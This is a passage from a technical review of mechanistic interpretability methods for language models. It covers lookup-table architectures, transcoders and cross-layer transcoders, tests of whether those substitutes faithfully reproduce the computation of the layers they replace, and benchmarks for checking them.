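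In a 12-layer model, a single Engram module worked best at layer 2. It became less useful in later layers, where the network has presumably already combined the tokens itself. It also did worse at layer 1, which the researchers attribute to the gate needing at least one round of attention before the residual stream contains enough context to judge a retrieved vector. Even a table built to look up two or three tokens therefore works better when the gate can use the rest of the text to suppress what it retrieves.

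They also switched off the tables in the finished model. It kept only 29% of its score on TriviaQA but 93% on a reading comprehension test, and they concluded that the tables are the model's main store of facts. The experiment can't establish this, because the model had never run without its tables during training, and the researchers warn that this mismatch adds noise. The entry for a name may contain facts about the person, or it may only identify the person so that later layers can supply the facts. Removing the entry would ruin the answer in either case. The model trained without tables scored almost as well on TriviaQA as the one trained with them, so the experts can evidently store most of the same facts.

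SCONE and Engram are good evidence that much of what a language model computes depends only on the last few tokens, and that a table can supply it. They are weaker evidence about the early layers of an ordinary model, since both models had their tables during training and kept all their layers. Neither model combines tokens by retrieval alone, because SCONE needs a transformer to compute its table entries and Engram needs context to determine when to use its entries. A lookup table is therefore a reasonable description of what the early layers output for names and stock phrases, but a poor guess about how they compute it.

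SCONE's table is easier to inspect than the implicit vocabulary of an ordinary model because its list of strings is complete. Anyone can check whether the list includes a particular chemical's name, although the main model may still recognise a name that the table lacks. Engram doesn't allow this check, because every string has rows in its table, including strings that nobody has ever written.

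## Transcoders: replacing a layer with a model of its inputs and outputs

SCONE and Engram have lookup tables from the start of training, whereas a transcoder is trained after the model is finished. Researchers record the inputs and outputs of one of the model's MLP layers, then train a second network, the transcoder, to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. They study the transcoder instead of the original layer because its parts are easier to name. The transcoder learns only from the layer's inputs and outputs, not its weights, so researchers need another experiment to show that any circuit they find in it also exists in the original layer.

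### Training the substitute

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, turned an idea that others had only proposed into a working method. Their transcoder is itself a small MLP with one very wide row of features:

z = ReLU(Ax + a)

T(x) = Dz + d

Here x is the vector that the original layer receives. Each row of A is a feature's encoder, which determines how strongly the feature responds to x. Each column of D is a feature's decoder, the vector that the feature adds to the output. Training minimises

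‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

A transcoder is trained with the same loss as a sparse autoencoder, except that it predicts the layer's output instead of reconstructing its own input. Its features connect the layer's input to its output, whereas an autoencoder's features describe what the activations contain at one point in the model.

A transcoder makes connections between features much easier to calculate. Suppose an autoencoder placed before an MLP layer has a feature for Polish surnames, and a researcher wants to know whether that feature drives another one after the layer. Without a transcoder, the path between them runs through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so the strength of the connection changes with the rest of the input. An experiment on one sentence might show that the Polish surname matters there, but not whether an English surname would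 have the same effect or whether the Polish one would matter in a different sentence.

With a transcoder in place of each layer, feature i in an earlier layer contributes the following to feature j in a later one, through the residual stream:

zᵢ × (dᵢ · aⱼ)

Only the activation zᵢ depends on the input, so researchers can calculate the product of i's decoder and j's encoder once for all text. Multiplying a feature's encoder by the token embeddings similarly gives every token in the vocabulary a score for how much it activates that feature. For one feature in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all pieces of European surnames, mostly Polish.

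Dunefsky and colleagues also compared how readable the two kinds of feature are by examining 50 transcoder features and 50 autoencoder features without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features, so transcoder features seem to be no less readable.

### Replacing every MLP layer

Models often strengthen the same feature over several layers, so using one transcoder per layer produces a chain of nearly identical features, each activating the next. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found a path of seven Copenhagen features when they applied per-layer transcoders to "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". They addressed this with the cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. This reduced the Copenhagen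 chain to features in layer 1.

The extra connections require a lot of compute. For a model with 17 MLP layers, a cross-layer transcoder needs 17 encoder matrices and 153 decoder matrices, and the number of decoder matrices grows with the square of the depth. Barez and colleagues put the compute for Gemma 2 9B at about 3,844 hours on an H100, a high-end AI processor.

A replacement model uses transcoder features in place of all the MLP layers. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues keep the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original model's run and add back the transcoder's error at each layer. They then draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the candidate next tokens. Each edge shows how much one node contributes to another. These graphs can have millions of edges, but the researchers could usually remove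 about nine-tenths of the nodes and lose only a fifth of the behaviour the graph explained.

One of their graphs is for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" in an 18-layer model. One path leads from "plays" and "sport" to features that make many sports more likely as the answer, and another leads from the name to basketball. Chughtai and colleagues had found a similar division among Pythia's attention heads. At "Jordan", a feature in layer 1 already responds to the two tokens "Michael Jordan" together, the kind of intermediate step the Google DeepMind team had failed to find in Pythia's neurons. But this feature belongs to the transcoder, so how the model's own neurons recognise the name remains unclear.

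After the corrections, the adjusted replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original, but this isn't evidence that the transcoder is good. A transcoder that always output zero would give the same match, because the corrections would supply the whole output of every layer. Its graph would contain errors in place of features.

A more informative test is to change a feature and check whether the change has the same effects in both models. One layer after a change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. The graphs also leave out how attention patterns arise. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph linked its answer, "B", to features that mark the correct option, but didn't show what had identified 1945 as correct.

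### A layer that computes absolute values

A transcoder could in principle reproduce a layer's outputs by a different mechanism from the one the layer uses. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), a preliminary note by an Anthropic researcher, argues that researchers underestimated this risk when they moved from autoencoders to transcoders. An autoencoder with awkward features can make a computation hard to follow but still describes what the activations contain, whereas a transcoder can misdescribe the computation itself.

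Each transcoder has to match its layer's output in a single step, which limits how far its computation can diverge from the layer's. Olah compared this to requiring two sorting programs to have the same memory contents after every operation, which would probably force them to be the same program. The toy model shows that the transcoder's computation can still differ from the layer's within a single step.

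The original layer takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, using two ReLU neurons for each:

|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

In the training inputs, each number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these inputs recovers the layer's neurons almost exactly. Olah then replaced 5% of the inputs with one particular list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder developed a new feature that contributes

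p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

The feature responds to p and outputs p, which is correct because the absolute values of p are p. But the original layer has no neuron for p and processes it like any other list, so the transcoder has memorised an input that the layer hasn't. The transcoder's features for the first three numbers have also shifted so that they no longer respond to p.

This happens because of the sparsity penalty. The layer's own mechanism needs three active features to process p, one for each nonzero number, while the memorised version needs only one. Memorising p therefore reduces the penalty every time p appears in the training data. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, the amount of memorisation depended on the product of the two.

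The memorised feature can be wrong on inputs close to p. With λ = 1 and b = 2, it gives the right output for p itself. But if the first number drops from 1 to 0.9, the layer returns 0.9, 1, 1 for the first three numbers, while the feature on its own returns 0.9, 0.9, 0.9. Inputs this close to p are rare in the training data, so the mistake hardly affects the average error.

Language models probably memorise some of their training text, and a faithful transcoder should have features for that text. But the name "Michael Jordan" is common in ordinary text, so training favours giving the transcoder a feature for it whether or not the model's layer processes it as a unit. The feature is hard to interpret because the transcoder's weights look the same in either case.

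### Matching the Jacobian

Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. These are the entries for the first three numbers at p, with λ = 1 for the memorised feature:

| | Change in input 1 | Change in input 2 | Change in input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1, original layer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output 2, original layer | 0 | 1 | 0 |
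| Output 3, original layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output 1, memorised feature | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output 2, memorised feature | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output 3, memorised feature | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the layer, each output depends only on its own input. In the memorised feature, every output depends on all three.

A layer's Jacobian reflects its mechanism more directly than the layer's output does. For a ReLU layer, the Jacobian is the sum, over the active neurons, of the product of each neuron's output weights and input weights. This sum stays the same if we reorder the neurons, or double a neuron's input weights and halve its output weights. The Jacobian therefore keeps the information in the weights that matters and discards arbitrary differences in neuron order and scaling.

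Jacobian matching adds a penalty to the transcoder's training for the difference between the two Jacobians:

‖J_MLP − J_T‖²

Calculating this in full would take far too much computation. In a model with 2,560 dimensions, each Jacobian has about 6.6 million entries, and there is a different one for every token. Olah instead multiplied both Jacobians by a random vector and compared the results. This takes little computation and, apart from a constant factor, gives the same penalty on average. In the toy model, this method removed the memorised feature, although the features for the first three numbers remained slightly distorted.

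The penalty requires the transcoder to match the layer in the immediate surroundings of each training input as well as at the input itself. Memorisation would show up as a mismatch in those surroundings. The transcoder is still untested on inputs far from anything in the training data.

Olah described two other problems. First, a transcoder can get around the sparsity penalty by giving a feature large weights and a very negative constant, so that the feature is barely active but still has a large effect on the Jacobian. Olah used a penalty that came closer to counting the active features, which made this harder. Second, because of superposition, a layer that spreads one feature over ten neurons should have a Jacobian with one strong pattern for that feature and nine weak ones for other things the neurons help represent. A good transcoder should ignore the weak patterns, so its Jacobian shouldn't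 match the layer's perfectly, and it isn't obvious how close the match should be.

### Two steps that become one

Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom, because their features can write to layers that haven't yet run. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, shows what can go wrong in a network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when its two inputs differ, so the answer is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. Each input is 1 or −1. The researchers set the weights by hand. The first layer computes

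e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and the second layer computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1. If c and d also differ, the four intermediate values add up to 2 and i is 1. If only one pair differs, they add up to 1 and i is 0.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reconstructed the output of both layers perfectly. Its only active features were eight in the first layer, which together form a lookup table. Four of them each activate on one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and write both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel the corresponding values. The resulting circuit therefore goes straight from the inputs to the answer. When the researchers trained a separate transcoder for each layer, the second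 one did learn the second step.

These 16 inputs are the whole domain, so no further test on inputs of this kind could distinguish the transcoder from the original network. Comparing activations layer by layer wouldn't help either, because they all match. Telling the two apart requires an intervention, such as blocking e, f, g and h from reaching the second layer. In the original network, i is then always 0, whereas the transcoder's final answer doesn't depend on e, f, g or h.

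The loss function encourages this shortcut. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues introduced, each active feature costs

λ tanh(c × ‖all its decoders‖ × activation)

where the middle factor is the length of the feature's decoders joined into one long vector. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a joint length of 2, because the length is the square root of 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. Four separate features, one per layer, would have a total length of 4. The tanh function also levels off, which makes further decoders even cheaper for a feature that is already strongly active. In transcoders that simply limit the number of active features, extra decoders are free. Training therefore favours an early feature that writes down what later layers would have computed.

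Transcoders used on real models may still learn this shortcut, even though a shallow network usually needs far more features than a deep one to do the same job. The researchers accept that a lookup table may be impractical when there are many more than 16 inputs, but these transcoders have up to tens of millions of features and need to save steps only on common text.

### Signs of the shortcut in GPT-2 and Gemma 2

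If the same thing happens in language models, cross-layer transcoders should do too much of their computation in early layers. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features per token as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had a similar number in every layer, so the activations don't explain the imbalance.

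The researchers also drew attribution graphs for several dozen prompts in Gemma 2 2B. With per-layer transcoders, every layer contributed about equally to the predicted token, but with a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all the contributions came from layers 0 and 1. This comparison is weaker because it used existing transcoders from two different teams, so the transcoders could differ in other ways.

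For one prompt, per-layer and cross-layer transcoders led to different theories of what the model does. Gemma 2 has memorised the MIT licence, a standard software licence, and completes "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". In the per-layer graph, two groups of features combine to produce the word. One makes forms of "sell" more likely, and the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and makes more such verbs likely. The cross-layer graph has nothing like the second group and looks like plain memorisation.

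Some evidence suggests that the verb features reflect something real. They responded to 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and to none of 20 other prompts. Suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect in a made-up licence. The true mechanism is still unknown, and the researchers acknowledge that the model may use a shallow lookup here and that the intermediate step may be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders.

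When the researchers first posted the work online, one commenter said that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy model on inputs other than 1 and −1. One researcher liked the test but thought faithfulness required more, since two different mechanisms can produce the same output for every input. The researcher is right about what faithfulness means, but the commenter's test is easier to apply to a real model.

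Another commenter pointed out that one layer is enough to compute the toy function and asked whether the missing step mattered. The researcher answered that a transcoder should show how the original network solved the task, and that the original network used two steps. A third commenter had already tried the fix the researchers considered most promising, penalising the decoders for each layer separately. In transcoders for Qwen 3, this did little to change how active features were distributed across layers. Either the fix is too weak or the joint length isn't the main cause.

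### Simplified models on new data

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) had already tested whether a simplified model that matches the original on familiar data also matches it on unfamiliar data. The same question applies to transcoders, but the paper simplified attention heads instead of MLP layers, so its results bear on transcoders only indirectly.

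They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent one that is still open. The models learned to do this almost perfectly, even for arrangements that weren't in their training data, but they were right about 75% of the time on deeper nesting.

The researchers then simplified the second layer's queries and keys by keeping only the directions along which they varied most. Four of the 32 dimensions were enough to give nearly the same predictions as the full model on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, the simplified model's predictions often differed from the full model's, which were still almost always right, so anyone studying the simplified version would have underestimated the full model. The strongest directions recorded whether the nesting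 depth was odd or even, but the full model also used weaker signals to tell exact depths apart.

Friedman and colleagues found the opposite effect with a different simplification, in which the head attends only to its highest-scoring position instead of dividing its attention. This version matched the original on new arrangements and did slightly better on deeper nesting, so it would have led researchers to overestimate the model.

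A similar gap appeared in four-layer models trained on Java code. Simplified heads matched the original less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The largest gap came from a head that helps copy a name used earlier in the program. With that head simplified, the model made the same prediction as the original for repeated words 75% of the time on Java and as little as 61% on the other languages. Java code with deeper nesting showed no such gap, perhaps because brackets in real programs come with other clues. A substitute therefore seems most likely to fail where the model follows a precise rule, which is also where researchers would most like to find a circuit.

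### How much a full replacement preserves

A full replacement using cross-layer transcoders keeps the original model's top prediction about half the time, according to the usual figure. That figure comes from the 18-layer model of 2025, and Barez and colleagues still cited it in late 2026. Ameisen and colleagues measured it without error corrections, and only on tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Agreement would presumably be higher on the easy tokens they left out. Barez and colleagues caution that there is little evidence about larger models or unfamiliar kinds of text.

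Transcoders can look more successful in an image generator than in a language model, because an image can look much the same despite many small errors that would change the next word of a sentence. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLP layers of the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell] with transcoders and left the attention layers alone. The new images kept the composition, object positions and style of the originals and differed mainly in textures, small objects and sharp edges, so the errors did not build up into a completely different picture.

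*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) tests the same substitutes under three conditions, which can reveal hidden differences between a substitute and the layer it replaces. In the first, each substitute receives the original model's activations. In the second, it receives activations that already contain the errors of earlier substitutes. In the third, it replaces its layer while all the other layers stay in place. If the substitutes copied each layer's computation, the three tests would give similar results. The paper also breaks up the model's own weights instead of imitating its layers. At every level of sparsity, this preserved the model's behaviour better than ordinary per-layer and cross-layer transcoders. Some of the advantage may come from the training objective, since the weight-based method was trained to match the model's final predictions and the transcoders were trained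 to match each layer's output.

### Transcoder features that are neurons

Researchers adopted transcoders because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. But in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that many transcoder features are copies of individual neurons. They examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, and counted a feature as a copy if its encoder and decoder both pointed in nearly the same direction as the weights of one neuron. They treated a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as Cammarata does.

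Neuron features are a minority of each transcoder's dictionary but activate much more often than the rest. In late layers, they account for more than half of all feature activations, and for 83% in the largest Gemma 3 model. They are much less common in early layers, where the athlete lookup takes place.

The remaining features have a weaker connection to the original layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the layer, as Olah had suggested, and found a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The neuron features alone also gave about 0.3, while all the others together gave about 0.05. Part of this difference follows from the definition, because a layer's Jacobian is built from its neurons and a copy of a neuron must match some of it. But features that captured real combinations of neurons should have contributed more than these did.

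They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 appeared in both, close to the 20,480 you get by counting each of the layer's neurons once per sign. In one type of transcoder, many of the other features had barely moved from their random starting directions. Making the transcoder wider therefore added many features, but few of them would appear again in a second run.

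The researchers also tried replacing a layer with only its few dozen most active neurons, applying a trained linear correction to their output. This kept the model's predictions closer to the original's than transcoders did, even though it reproduced the layer's output less accurately. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs apparently doesn't affect the model's predictions.

Llama's addition neurons and the digit-pair features in Claude's transcoder may differ because the models differ, or only because researchers used different methods to study them. In three transcoders for Llama, Shabalin and Piotrowski found features that copy the addition neurons and respond to similar combinations of numbers. Removing these features' contributions cut the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. At least for Llama, then, both methods lead to the same main components. Claude's neurons aren't public, so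 outside researchers can't run the same comparison on Claude.

Transcoders still do some things better than neurons. For common two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase 76% of the time, while the best-matching neuron almost never did. The Russian word for "red" activated three Gemma neurons that each had several functions, but the transcoder had features specifically for red. Shabalin and Piotrowski aren't sure that the model itself represents such features. They also have preliminary evidence against cross-layer connections. In two open cross-layer transcoders, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, as one would expect if those features replace several steps with one.

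### A model whose features are known

None of these comparisons has a correct answer to check against. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) introduces a five-layer language model, trained on simple children's stories, for which the correct answer is known. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only eight can be active at a time, so every output is a sum of eight known vectors. The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. For example, one responds to loud noises and another to the moral at the end of a story.

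The researchers trained an autoencoder and a transcoder on the third layer, each with 8,192 features and eight active at a time. For every neuron, they found the learned feature with the most similar output vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder. The transcoder's reconstruction error was also 3.8 times lower. The transcoder still outperformed the autoencoder when they changed the number of active features or the method of selecting them.

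Korznikov and colleagues think transcoders benefit from having a harder task than autoencoders. An autoencoder receives the vector it has to reproduce, while a transcoder has to predict that vector from the layer's input. There are many ways to split each vector into a few parts, and an autoencoder can learn any that gives a small error. A transcoder's features also have to be active for the right inputs, which rules out many of the false solutions.

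The experiment supports using transcoders over autoencoders to study computation, but conditions were unusually good for both methods because the layer was sparse and the researchers knew how many features to look for. Even so, the transcoder's average match was well short of 1. Korznikov and colleagues also trained an ordinary dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one, and found that each of its neurons mixed about 150 of the original neurons. A harder test would be to train a transcoder on that dense layer and see how many of the 8,192 original neurons it recovers.
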